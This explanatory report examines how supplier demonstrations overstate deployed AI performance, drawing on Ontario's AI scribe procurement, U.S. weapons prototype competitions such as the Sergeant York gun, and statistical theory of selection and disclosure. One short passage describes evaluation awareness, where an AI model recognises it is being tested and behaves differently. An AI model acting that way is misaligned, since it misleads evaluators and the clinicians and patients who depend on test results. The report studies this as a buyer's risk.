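# How well pre-award capability demonstrations predict the behaviour of deployed AI systems

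## What pre-award demonstrations are and what buyers want them to predict

A pre-award demonstration shows a buyer what a product can do before the buyer decides which supplier gets the contract (the award). It may be a film, a live presentation, a score on a public test or a trial that the buyer runs. Armed forces have long chosen aircraft and guns this way, and governments and companies now choose artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way too. The buyer has to infer from a short demonstration how the product will later perform with its real users and on their real work, which this report calls deployed performance. The overstatement is how much better the product looked in the demonstration than it performed once deployed.

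Ontario, Canada, recently used a demonstration to choose suppliers of AI scribes, programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the doctor's note. Its purchasing agency, Supply Ontario, launched a list of approved suppliers in April 2025. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how companies qualified. Every bidder received the same two recordings of simulated consultations, ran them through its own system without the buyer watching, and returned the notes with a signed statement that nobody had edited them. Medical professionals then marked the notes.

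Of the 20 systems that won approval, 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine made things up, such as a finding of "no masses" when nobody had mentioned masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two recordings. They passed anyway because accuracy was worth 20 points out of 530, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159. Bidders needed 371 points overall, with no minimum for accuracy. The average approved supplier scored 405, including 12 for accuracy, so it would have passed by 22 points even with a zero for accuracy.

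The buyer could see two notes per supplier and a lot of paperwork, but not how many times a supplier had run each recording before choosing a note to send. The auditor raised repeated runs as a risk but did not report that any supplier had done this. The buyer also could not see how the systems coped with strong accents, because it asked suppliers to describe their safeguards against bias and did not ask for test results. The notes probably made the systems look better than they were, though two recordings are far too few to estimate any system's error rate. Doctors heard a firmer claim. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons to learn* (2026), two physicians recall an assurance that approved scribes met "provincial requirements for clinical functions, privacy, and secure data storage."

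### Who controls the demonstration

The forms of demonstration differ most in how much the supplier controls. The table lists them from most supplier control to least.

| Form | Who chooses the tasks | Who runs the system | What the buyer can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's video | Supplier | Supplier | Failed takes, editing, help from staff off camera |
| Live supplier demonstration | Supplier | Supplier, in front of the buyer | Rehearsal, and the tasks the supplier avoided |
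| Public benchmark score | Outside researchers, who often publish the tasks | Often the supplier | Tuning to the published tasks, and how little they may resemble the buyer's work |
| Buyer-run trial | Buyer | Buyer's staff, sometimes with the supplier's help | Rare failures that a short trial will not turn up |
| Prototype competition | Buyer | Buyer's testers, with rival products under the same conditions | Changes between the prototype and the finished product |
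| Operational test | Testers independent of the supplier | Typical users | Conditions that no test can stage |

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A prototype is an early working version built to expose risks before the buyer commits to production. A contest between rival prototypes is called a fly-off for aircraft or a shoot-off for guns. A demonstration is curated if the supplier chose its tasks, its conditions or which attempts to publish. The demonstrations in the first two rows are nearly always curated.

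The ranking reflects who controls the demonstration, not how honest they are, so a scrupulous company's video may be a better guide than a sloppy trial. Real purchases can also fit more than one row. In Ontario, the buyer chose the tasks but the suppliers ran the machines, so the exercise was roughly a buyer-run trial in which the suppliers controlled the most important part. The Auditor General of Ontario recommended mandatory live demonstrations, and Supply Ontario agreed to "consider" them. A live session would stop a supplier from quietly rerunning a recording. But if the supplier also chose the consultation, the buyer would lose the one real strength of the original exercise, which was that every supplier faced the same two patients.

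Engineers divide the formal tests in the last row into two kinds. A developmental test checks whether a system meets its technical specifications, usually under controlled conditions. An operational test has typical users work with the system in conditions as close to real use as testers can arrange. For a scribe, a developmental test might count the wrong words in transcripts of clean audio. An operational test would put the scribe in a busy clinic for a month, with doctors who had only the ordinary training, and count the errors that reached patients' files.

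The U.S. Code defines a weapon's operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to find out whether the weapon is effective and suitable for use by typical military users. Computer modelling, simulation and the study of design documents do not count on their own. A companion section, *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, bars the supplier's employees from conducting the test of a major weapon, except in roles they would also fill in combat, such as maintenance. The Department of Defense may not go beyond a small first production run until the test is complete. The operational test fits the table slightly awkwardly because it normally comes after the development contract and before the decision to buy in quantity. For AI, the department's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests, and its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial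 Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental ones.

With AI, it also matters which parts of the product are demonstrated. The Ontario audit defines an AI model as a program trained on data to recognise patterns or make decisions, and an AI system as software that uses AI to solve a particular business or operational problem. The scribe a doctor uses is a system. It includes the model, the microphone, the note templates, the supplier's instructions to the model, the screen that shows the draft and, in practice, the doctor who is supposed to read it. The Ontario minister responsible for procurement pointed to the doctor's role when he answered the audit, telling reporters that humans were still part of the equation, according to CP24 (2026). He has a point, since a wrong drug name does no harm if a doctor catches it. But the software did not require doctors to confirm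 that they had checked the note, and the procurement test covered only the notes.

A supplier can also change any of these parts after the award, including the model itself, while the product keeps its name. Ontario's scoring encouraged this by giving bidders points for continuously monitoring and improving the accuracy of their notes. The criterion is sensible, but it meant that the version the evaluators scored would not be in use for long.

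### The level of performance and the order of the candidates

Predictive validity is how well test results predict results in later use. The term comes from psychology, where it might describe how well an entrance exam predicts students' grades. Buyers cannot assume that tests of AI systems have high predictive validity. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a system's performance may not correlate directly with its performance in operation.

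A demonstration can track performance in use by level, if the system performs as well in use as it did in the demonstration, or by order, if the supplier that came first in the demonstration also comes first in use. A test can predict one well and the other badly.

Alder, Birch and Cedar are three invented suppliers of scribes. The figures are the number of notes per hundred with no serious error.

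| Supplier | Demonstration | In use, equal overstatement | In use, Alder rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 95 | 80 | 68 |
| Birch | 90 | 75 | 75 |
| Cedar | 85 | 70 | 70 |

In the middle column of results, every system does 15 points worse in use than it did in the demonstration. The demonstration ranked the systems correctly, and its scores have a perfect correlation of 1.0 with those in use, but it overstated how well each system would perform. A hospital that bought Alder would have bought the best of the three, but it would have planned for five bad notes in a hundred and received 20. If it had hired only enough staff to catch five, it would have had too few to catch the rest.

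The last column shows how the order breaks. Suppose Alder had practised on recordings very like the ones in the demonstration, so that its score there overstated its real performance by 27 points and not 15. Now it is the worst of the three, and the buyer has picked it. The arithmetic is simple. Write *d* for a supplier's demonstration score, *u* for its score in use and *o* for the overstatement, so that *u* = *d* − *o*. Then for Alder (A) and Birch (B):

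*u*<sub>A</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub> = (*d*<sub>A</sub> − *d*<sub>B</sub>) − (*o*<sub>A</sub> − *o*<sub>B</sub>)

Alder led Birch by 5 points in the demonstration, but its score overstated its performance in use by 12 points more than Birch's did, so in use it trails by 7. A ranking fails when the leader's overstatement exceeds a rival's by more than the leader's margin. In a close contest, a small difference in overstatement is enough to reverse the order. A test that inflates every score equally, even by a large amount, can still be a decent way to choose.

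A demonstration can also predict each candidate's score closely but rank the candidates wrongly. If three candidates score 90, 89 and 88 in a trial and then 88, 89 and 90 in use, each trial score is within two points of the later one, but the order is reversed. Few buyers would mind, because the candidates were practically the same.

A buyer that must buy a system and is only choosing a supplier needs to know the order in which suppliers rank, while a buyer deciding whether to buy at all, or how much human checking to pay for, needs to know the level of performance to expect. Ontario mostly needed the level, because it approved every supplier above a threshold and left doctors to choose among them.

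### Fly before you buy

The American military has the longest record of buyers dealing with this problem. *The Nature and Role of Prototyping in Weapon System Development* (Drezner, 1992) traces a cycle in its use of prototypes. Building and flying prototypes of new aircraft was customary before 1940 and remained fairly common into the 1950s. The practice declined with the "total system concept", which arrived early in that decade.

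As Deputy Secretary of Defense around 1970, David Packard brought prototypes back by pushing a policy that people called "fly before you buy". In testimony of September 1971, which Acquisition Talk's *David Packard pitches prototyping* (2018) reproduces, he blamed high costs and poor results on "excessive reliance on paper studies and paper analysis" and on starting production before development had gone far enough. Acquisition Talk's *Packard's fly-before-you-buy principle* (2020) covers two cases that correspond to the two questions above. The attack aircraft programme that produced the A-10 flew two rival designs, the YA-9 and the YA-10. For the B-1 bomber, Packard told Congress in March 1971, two competing designs would have cost too much, so one contractor would build three prototypes for thorough testing before any decision on production. The Air Force could learn something about level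 from testing one company's bomber, but it could learn about order only from the fly-off.

According to Drezner, the services resisted the policy and never fully applied it. Worry about testing persisted, and in 1983 Congress created an independent Director of Operational Test and Evaluation inside the Pentagon. The Senate vote was 91 to 5, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026). In *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, the campaign group POGO links the new office to malfunctions of the M16 rifle in Vietnam and the embarrassing tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Under present law, the director approves the plans for operational tests of major weapons, then reports on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. Congress must receive that report unaltered, although the Secretary of Defense may attach comments.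 The director may advise on developmental tests but may not take responsibility for them.

The office had no permanent director until April 1985. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, then examined the operational tests of six weapons. GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* (1988) concluded that the tests tended to make the weapons look better than they were likely to in combat, and that the office's reports to Congress did the same. The auditors judged how realistic the tests were but had no combat results to compare them with, so the overstatement is an expert inference, not a measurement. Still, the finding concerns the most independent form of demonstration in the table.

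Packard returned in 1986 as chairman of a presidential commission, which argued that prototypes would help the Pentagon choose suppliers, show early whether new technology was workable and improve cost estimates. The Pentagon added prototyping to its regulations the next year. Drezner looked for these benefits in published information on 287 systems and a survey of 41 programmes, and found few significant differences in cost growth or delay between programmes with prototypes and those without. This may be because managers build prototypes for the riskier projects. Drezner also stresses that a prototype is not a complete system and concentrates on the parts most likely to go wrong, which makes it hard to infer the final system's performance from it.

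In 2009 Congress went further and required competitive prototyping, with prototypes from at least two suppliers, before a major weapon could enter full engineering development. Officials could waive the rule if prototypes would cost more than they were worth or if the rule would obstruct critical national security objectives. Fast (2016), in *An Assessment of Early Competitive Prototyping for Major Defense Acquisition Programs*, counted about 28 programmes under the rule. Eight got waivers, seven built no early prototypes and 13 did some prototyping. Fast credits early competition with lower unit costs, although unit costs also fell in four of the seven programmes that built no early prototypes. Fast's findings on costs and Drezner's on delays don't show whether the winner of a competition became the better weapon.

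In May 2025 the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) cut the testing office to 30 civilian posts. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the remaining staff had too much work and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

The history of military procurement is useful to AI buyers because it covers both the demonstrations and how the products later performed in use. The military held contests under known rules, bought the winners and then used them for decades, often under the scrutiny of auditors. Most AI purchases are too recent to have a comparable record of use. The suppliers' incentives are also much the same, since an aircraft maker with a contract at stake has every reason to show its product at its best.

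Two differences limit the comparison. The first is how quickly the product can change. An aircraft changes over years between the fly-off and the squadron, whereas a software supplier can replace the model behind a product overnight. Participants in a discussion published by the C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, said the findings on the Ontario scribes applied to the tools in use up to summer 2025. They added that accuracy can rise or fall after that, so somebody has to keep checking it.

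The other difference, which has no real counterpart in the weapons record, is that an AI model may be able to tell from the material in front of it that it is being tested. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, though test recognition is a plainer name. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, a demonstration can overstate its performance even if the supplier does not cheat. Having the buyer design and run the trial would not solve this, because the model may still recognise that it is being tested.

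## Theory: why selected and rehearsed trials overstate performance

A demonstration can overstate a product's performance even if nobody lies and no model detects that it is being tested. Statisticians and economists have worked out several ways this happens, and a remedy for one often doesn't fix another. Some mainly distort the measured level of performance, while others also change how the candidates rank.

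### Publishing the best take

Suppose a robot manages a task 30% of the time and its maker films ten attempts. All ten fail with probability 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%, so the maker comes away with at least one good film about 97% of the time. For a success rate *p* and *n* independent attempts:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

| True success rate | 1 take | 10 takes | 100 takes |
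|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 30% | 30% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 70% | 70% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A robot that works 30% of the time is almost as likely to succeed at least once in ten takes as one that works 70% of the time, so film of a successful take looks much the same for both. If a buyer starts out thinking the two robots equally likely, a success in a single take should raise the probability of the better one to 70%, while a success picked from ten takes should raise it only to 51%.

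The formula treats attempts as independent, but often they aren't. A robot that can't grip glass will drop the same tumbler ten times, so extra takes may help the supplier less than the table suggests.

Selection can reverse the ranking of candidates when some suppliers choose their demonstration from more attempts than others. Suppose one supplier films a single attempt by a system that works 60% of the time, while another films ten attempts by a system that works 30% of the time and shows the best one. Only the worse system will have a success to show in 39% of such comparisons, and only the better system in under 2%.

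With graded scores, such as marks for a doctor's note, the gain from picking the best run depends on how much the system's scores vary from run to run. James Smith and Robert Winkler calculated this gain in a 2006 paper, which *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reprints in part. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two runs beats the system's mean by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the best of five by 1.16 and the best of ten by 1.54. A scribe whose marks have a standard deviation of 5 points would gain about 8 points if its maker could identify and submit the best of ten notes. Ontario's suppliers had the opportunity to do this because they were not observed.

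When systems are equally variable, reporting the best of ten trials raises all their scores by the same 8 points, so their ranking doesn't change. But an erratic system gains more than a steady one. A system that averages 72 with a standard deviation of 10 will score about 87 on its best of ten trials, while one that averages 80 with a standard deviation of 2 will score about 83. Best-of-ten selection therefore favours inconsistent systems, although hospitals want scribes to be consistent.

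### Buying the top scorer

The same arithmetic applies when the buyer does the selecting. Suppose five honest suppliers each take the same fair test once. Their true success rates average 70%, with a standard deviation of 5 points, and chance shifts each score up or down, also with a standard deviation of 5 points. On average, the winner scores about 78% on the test but succeeds about 74% of the time after the award.

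Economists call this the winner's curse when it happens in auctions. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) describes firms bidding for the oil under an unexplored tract. A firm is more likely to win if it has overestimated the oil, so winners find, on average, less than they estimated. Anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate faces a version of the same problem, which Smith and Winkler named the "optimizer's curse".

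The proof that Ben-Haim gives takes two inequalities. Call the top scorer W and the truly best candidate B, and write *d* for a demonstration score and *u* for performance in use, as before:

*d*<sub>W</sub> − *u*<sub>W</sub> ≥ *d*<sub>W</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub> ≥ *d*<sub>B</sub> − *u*<sub>B</sub>

The first inequality holds because B is at least as good in use as W, and the second because W scored at least as high as B. If the test is fair to every candidate, the last expression averages zero, so the winner's overstatement averages zero or more. This is true whether or not the test errors follow a bell curve.

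To find how large it is, let *m* be the average true performance across suppliers, *τ* the standard deviation of true performance and *σ* the standard deviation of luck. The best straight-line prediction of *u* from *d* has a slope *k* equal to the covariance of the two divided by the variance of *d*. Luck is unrelated to quality, so the covariance is just *τ*². The variance of the scores is *τ*² + *σ*². That gives the shrinkage formula:

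expected *u* = *m* + *k*(*d* − *m*), where *k* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

In the example, *k* is 25/50, or one half, and the scores have a standard deviation of √50, about 7.1 points. The highest of five scores is on average 1.16 × 7.1 ≈ 8.2 points above the mean, at 78.2. Half of that lead is luck, so the winner's expected true score is 74.1. The formula applies to every score, including the winner's, so a buyer who has shrunk the scores does not need to correct again for having picked the highest.

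Smith and Winkler recommend this kind of correction, which combines the estimate with the decision-maker's prior beliefs. Ben-Haim objects that somebody has to supply those beliefs. A buyer can estimate *m* and *τ* from the candidates' own scores, but scores from five suppliers give an unreliable estimate. Past competitions would give a better one if anyone had kept the results.

Adding bidders worsens the winner's curse, but the buyer still tends to get a better system. With ten suppliers, the winner would score about 81% in the trial and about 75% in deployment. Compared with having fewer bidders, the buyer gains roughly one point of real performance, but its forecast overstates that performance by roughly one more point.

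When every supplier's score is equally subject to luck, shrinkage pulls all the scores towards the mean without changing their order. The top scorer therefore still has the highest expected performance, although another supplier may actually be better. In the five-supplier example, the truly best supplier would deliver about 76% on average, a little under two points more than the top scorer. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, call this shortfall regret and distinguish it from the winner's overstatement, which is about four points here. In their simulations of online experiments, no correction worked best for every purpose. They recommend the raw scores for choosing the winner, as opposed to forecasting its performance.

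Smith and Winkler also calculated how often the top scorer is the best of three candidates with evenly spaced true values, and how far its score overstates its true value. Their original paper had the first set of figures right but understated the second, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected. Suppose the test error is 5 points. If neighbouring candidates are one point apart, the buyer picks the best one 42% of the time and overestimates the winner by about 4 points. At five points apart, the figures are 73% and 2.7 points, and at ten they are 92% and about one point. Wrong picks are most common when the candidates are close together, and the buyer then loses little performance by choosing the wrong one.

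Ranking by raw score is less reliable when the scores have different test errors. Suppose Alder scores 82 on a short test with an error of 10 points, and Birch scores 78 on a longer test with an error of 5. Using the same mean and spread as before, Alder's score shrinks to 72.4 and Birch's to 74, so the buyer should prefer Birch. This problem arises whenever a buyer compares scores from tests of different lengths.

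Luck that all suppliers share does not change their ranking. In Ontario, for example, an unusually easy recording would have lifted every supplier's score. Smith and Winkler point out that the expected disappointment shrinks when errors in the estimates move together.

### Preparing for the test

Selection and luck leave the product as it was. Preparation changes it, sometimes for the worse.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills on the exam. In 1989, one teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her students the answers.

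In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, a worker divides effort between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. If both tasks draw on the same pool of attention, any bonus for the measured task leads the worker to put all their effort into it. When the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract therefore pays a flat wage, even if the worker doesn't mind risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why homeowners seldom offer builders a bonus for finishing on time. The builder would hurry, and the homeowner has no good way to measure how careful the work is.

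When the tasks compete less directly, some bonus can be worthwhile. With no measurement error, the best one is:

bonus = *B*<sub>1</sub> − *B*<sub>2</sub> × (*C*<sub>12</sub> / *C*<sub>22</sub>)

*B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> are how much the employer gains from a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. *C*<sub>12</sub> is how much effort on the measured task raises the cost of further effort on the unmeasured one, and *C*<sub>22</sub> is how quickly that cost rises with effort on the unmeasured task itself. The ratio *C*<sub>12</sub>/*C*<sub>22</sub> is the amount of unmeasured work that each extra unit of measured work displaces. If practice on one task makes the other easier, *C*<sub>12</sub> is negative and the bonus should be larger.

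A contract award acts as a large bonus for whatever the demonstration measures, and a buyer running a competition can't easily reduce it. Suppose Alder and Birch each have 100 engineer-days to prepare for a trial that uses only clear speech, but half of the hospital's patients are hard to understand. Both scribes start at 70 good notes per hundred on each kind of speech, and *x* days of work on one kind raise that score by 2√*x*. Birch splits its time equally and reaches 84 on both. Alder spends all its time on clear speech and reaches 90 on it, but stays at 70 on unclear speech.

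Alder leads the trial by 90 to 84, but Birch leads in the hospital by 84 to 80. When companies game a trial equally, the ranking stays accurate but every buyer still gets a worse product. If both companies had done what Alder did, they would have tied in the trial and in use, and the hospital would have had a scribe four points worse than the one Birch could have built.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a statistical regularity tends to break down once somebody uses it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For a buyer, this means evidence of a test's predictive validity can become outdated. A benchmark may have tracked usefulness well among systems whose makers ignored it, but that is weak evidence that it will do so among systems whose makers tuned them to the benchmark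 to win a contract.

A test can still work despite the law, and whether it does depends partly on the sign of *C*<sub>12</sub>. If the trial fairly samples the hospital's whole caseload and suppliers can't see the cases beforehand, the surest way to prepare is to build a better scribe. Preparation distorts the result when a supplier can tell which parts of the job will be scored.

### Conditions that change after the award

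Even an honest, unrehearsed trial that the buyer repeated a thousand times would predict deployed performance badly if the test conditions differed too much from those of the job. Repeating the trial reduces the effect of chance on the result but doesn't correct for that difference.

It helps to change one condition at a time, from the demonstration to real use, and record the expected score after each change. Write *s*<sub>0</sub> for the expected score under demonstration conditions and *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>6</sub> for the scores after each of six changes. Then, with *o* as the overstatement:

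*o* = (*d* − *s*<sub>0</sub>) + (*s*<sub>0</sub> − *s*<sub>1</sub>) + (*s*<sub>1</sub> − *s*<sub>2</sub>) + … + (*s*<sub>5</sub> − *s*<sub>6</sub>)

The first bracket covers luck and the choice of takes, and the others cover changes in conditions. The invented figures below show how the share of good notes from Alder's scribe might fall from 95% to 80% through changes in conditions alone.

| Change | Good notes per hundred | Points lost |
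|---|---|---|
| None: the demonstration | 95 | |
| Tasks: real consultations replace scripted ones | 90 | 5 |
| Users: ordinary doctors replace the supplier's staff | 87 | 3 |
| Environment: a noisy clinic replaces a quiet room | 82 | 5 |
| Opponents: nobody is trying to defeat a scribe | 82 | 0 |
| Version: the supplier updates the model | 84 | −2 |
| Time: new drugs and new forms of note appear | 80 | 4 |

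The update helps, so its entry is negative. Users can also improve as they learn how a system behaves, and a product may in principle perform better in use than in the demonstration.

Opponents matter much more for a missile or a fraud detector. Their behaviour is also the hardest condition to reproduce before the award, because an enemy or a fraudster adapts to the system the buyer deploys.

The brackets always add up to the total, but the share attributed to each condition can depend on the order of the changes. Noise might lower the score by two points when actors read a script and by five when real patients interrupt each other, so the environment's share is larger if the tester changes the tasks first. Separating such effects completely would require testing all 64 combinations of the six conditions, which no buyer is likely to do. The breakdown is therefore more useful for deciding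 which conditions to investigate than for measuring the exact effect of each.

A change in conditions can change the ranking of candidates when some tolerate it better than others. An AI scribe developed on studio recordings might lose 12 points in a noisy clinic, while one developed in clinics loses two. A model that recognises tests raises the same problem, because being tested is itself a condition that no longer applies after the award.

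### What suppliers leave out

Suppliers usually know more about their product than they show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) opens with an investor who watches a firm's "impressive demonstration of its new technology," and reviews the theory of such situations, whose best-known result is surprisingly optimistic.

In Milgrom's 1981 model, a salesman has several pieces of data about a product. He can withhold any of them but can't falsify them, perhaps because a demonstration would expose him. Milgrom proves that the salesman ends up revealing everything relevant to the purchase, because the buyer assumes the worst about anything missing. He credits the economist Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

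Kevin Smith of Stanford explains the logic with students' grades in his lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Suppose grades are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0 and only students with 3.8 or more reveal theirs. The silent students then average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 does better by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average among silent students drops to 2.45, and those above it reveal their grades too. This continues until anyone who stays silent is assumed to have the lowest grade.

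A buyer can apply this argument to a curated demonstration. If a scribe maker reports results for six kinds of consultation and omits the other four, the buyer should assume the omitted results are bad. But the buyer's rules must let it act on that assumption. A points system that gives no credit for extra evidence and deducts nothing for missing results removes the pressure to disclose on which the argument depends.

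Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to look at only a few of the salesman's results. In one equilibrium, the salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A supplier's selected demonstrations can then be quite informative, provided the buyer knows how many results they were chosen from. A system that works 30% of the time has a 2.7% chance of three successes in three attempts, but a 99.8% chance of at least three in thirty.

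Buyers often don't know that number, and the reassuring result depends on their knowing it. Milgrom effectively assumes that the buyer can check a claim such as "I have reported everything I know." Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studies managers who stay silent about what they know. In Dye's model, as Smith's slides describe it, a manager may have no information and be unable to prove that. Managers with bad news can then stay silent without being distinguished from those who have nothing to report.

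Suppose scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a quarter of suppliers never ran the test. Tested suppliers hide any score below some threshold *T*. A supplier that scored exactly *T* does equally well by disclosing or staying silent, so *T* must equal the average quality of all silent suppliers, which makes it 33. The quarter that never ran the test average 50. Another quarter of all suppliers scored below 33 and hid the result, and they average 17. Together the two groups average 33, so buyers who can't tell silent suppliers apart will treat one that scored 5 as if it were worth 33.

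A sceptical buyer in this model values the silent suppliers correctly on average but can't rank them. If only one supplier in twenty lacked the test result, the threshold would fall to about 18. Buyers therefore learn most by asking for results that any serious supplier must already have. Smith also covers models in which disclosure is costly. If scores are evenly spread, a cost worth 10 points keeps every supplier scoring below 20 silent, even when the buyer knows that they all have the evidence.

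A buyer does worse if it trustingly assumes that every silent supplier in the first example has the average score of 50. Every supplier below 50 then stays silent, so the silent group really averages 35 and the buyer overestimates it by 15 points. The buyer would also prefer a silent supplier whose true score is 10 to one that disclosed a score of 45.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment in which some participants decided whether to disclose private information to others. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they had repeated feedback, and the senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average. This is discouraging for an agency that buys a type of system once in ten years and seldom learns what the losing suppliers were hiding. However, Smith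 notes that real managers often disclose bad news, more often than these models can explain. Reputation and the fear of lawsuits are possible reasons, and both might discourage concealment by a supplier that hopes to sell to the same government again.

A supplier that hides nothing can still gain by choosing an easy test. Suppose 30% of products are good and a buyer will buy only if the chance of getting a good one is at least half. With an accurate test, the buyer would buy 30% of the time. Now suppose the supplier commits, before seeing any result, to a test that all good products and three in seven bad ones pass. Then 60% of products pass and exactly half of those are good, so a buyer who fully understands the test still buys them all. *Demonstrations and Price Competition in New Product Release* (Boleslavsky, Cotton and Gurnani, 2015) likewise treats how informative a demonstration is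 as something the seller controls.

### What a curated demonstration can prove

A single success without hidden human help proves that the system can do the task at least once, however many takes it required. That may be the main thing a buyer needs to know when deciding whether to fund further development. But one success sets almost no lower bound on the system's reliability. A system that succeeds once in two hundred attempts has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once in ten takes.

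A poor curated demonstration is much more informative than a good one. If a supplier made ten attempts and still has no success to show, the system probably fails most of the time. The chance of ten straight failures is 60% for a system that works 5% of the time and 3% for one that works 30% of the time. A buyer can reasonably treat a supplier's selected examples as close to the best results it will see, and reject the product if they aren't good enough.

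Selection can also help a buyer when the supplier chooses examples for their relevance. A hospital learns more from two consultations in its own specialty than from twenty in others, even if the supplier picked the two. *Persuasion Through Selective Disclosure*, a theoretical paper on marketing and political campaigns, shows that both senders and receivers of information can benefit from such selection.

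The best of several attempts can accurately predict deployed performance if the user will be able to select in the same way. If a coding program has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it will succeed about 97% of the time when it can make up to ten attempts and keep the first that passes a reliable set of checks. The buyer's remaining concern is then the cost of the failed attempts. But a doctor with a full waiting room can't read ten versions of every note to find the right one, so a demonstration that shows only the best version overstates the performance the doctor will get.

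## Case studies: weapon prototype competitions and what the winners did later

Prototype competitions remove some of these distortions but not others. Auditors and analysts followed several winners of American weapon competitions of the 1970s and 1980s closely enough to show what the tests had missed.

### The Sergeant York gun

In February 1977 the U.S. Army set out to buy an anti-aircraft gun that would protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) covers the programme from start to finish. The gun had a crew of three and twin 40-millimetre cannon aimed by a radar and a computer. The Army planned to buy 614 of them for $4.04 billion and hoped to have the first in service within about six and a half years.

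To save time, the Army chose two of five companies, Ford Aerospace and General Dynamics, and mostly left them alone for 29 months. Officials visited each company for two days every quarter and read its reports. Each gun had to meet 12 firm requirements, but the companies could trade 43 others against cost, and Ford left out night vision to keep its price down. Both companies had to use components that already worked in other weapons, starting with the chassis of an existing tank. The Army expected the main remaining job to be fitting the parts together, which proved much harder than it had thought.

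The shoot-off began in June 1980 and was the Army's first chance to test either gun. Both prototypes were so unfinished that the Army cancelled a planned 30-day demonstration, and the shoot-off ended about two months late. Both guns had many faults. The Army preferred Ford's gun and gave Ford the contract in May 1981.

GAO had advised in January 1980 that the Army should develop both prototypes further before choosing, because important tests of durability and maintenance would otherwise come after the choice. The Pentagon replied that Army engineers expected the two guns to be about equally durable, so the tests would not affect the competition, and that it needed the time and money elsewhere. This was a reasonable argument for choosing between the guns without the tests, but the Army also needed to know how durable the winner was before committing to buy it.

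The Army also postponed tests of the gun's cold-weather performance, its transport between theatres, and electromagnetic interference. Before deciding on production, it did not plan to fully assess whether its soldiers could operate and maintain the gun, or how the gun would perform as part of a larger force in combat.

Ford's contract gave the Army three options to buy guns at fixed prices. The first covered 50 guns, the second 96 and the third 130, which the Army later cut to 117. The options fell due a year apart, starting in May 1982, regardless of test results. Ford had offered the prices while it still had a rival, so they were attractive, and the Army would lose them if it delayed. Officials gave this reason for proceeding when GAO urged caution. The Army exercised the first two options on schedule, ordering 146 guns at target prices of $350.1 million and $438.5 million.

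Over the winter of 1981–82 the Army checked whether Ford had fixed the faults its gun had shown in the shoot-off, and found that some remained. Officials supported the first purchase anyway, because the gun met most of its performance requirements. A seven-month test of reliability and durability came next. After three attempts to show that the prototype was ready, the Army's testers declared it unsuitable for testing and stopped.

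Connor (1984), a senior GAO official, told a Senate committee about a durability test in which the gun was supposed to fire 15,000 rounds and travel 4,000 miles. It fired about 3,600 rounds, because time ran short, and travelled less than 300 miles, because its subsystems kept failing. The only sign of this in the data sheet sent to Congress was a note that the Army had conducted fewer events than planned. This distortion differed from those in the shoot-off because the testers knew how badly the test had gone and the members of Congress voting on the funding did not.

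By 1984 the Office of the Secretary of Defense was uneasy, and at its insistence the Army ran a five-day trial that July with three production guns. Ford maintained and repaired the guns and processed the data. The trial was too small and unrealistic to be conclusive, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger held back the third purchase until the Army had run a proper operational test.

### One operational test and two verdicts

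The decisive tests ended in mid-1985, when the Sergeant York was already in its fourth year of production. In the developmental test of production guns, it met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications that the Army tested, or 86.5%. That percentage gives trivial and vital specifications the same weight, and Army analysts considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant.

| Measure | Required | Achieved |
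|---|---|---|
| Hours between failures, power and actuation system | 260 | 36 |
| Hours between failures, whole gun | 37 | 21 (estimate) |
| Share of time available for operations | 90% | 64% at best |
| Average repair time | 0.5 or 1 hour, depending on who made the repair | 2 hours |

The availability and repair figures come from the operational test, held from April to June. The 64% availability figure excluded time the gun spent waiting for logistics support or for administrative reasons. The Army's test agency estimated that including those delays would have lowered availability to 33%.

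The operational test produced 51 valid mock battles of 30 minutes each. The Sergeant York defended the ground force in some battles, and the Vulcan, the older gun it was meant to replace, did so in the others. The Sergeant York would pass if the force's losses to air attack were 27 to 36% lower than with the Vulcan.

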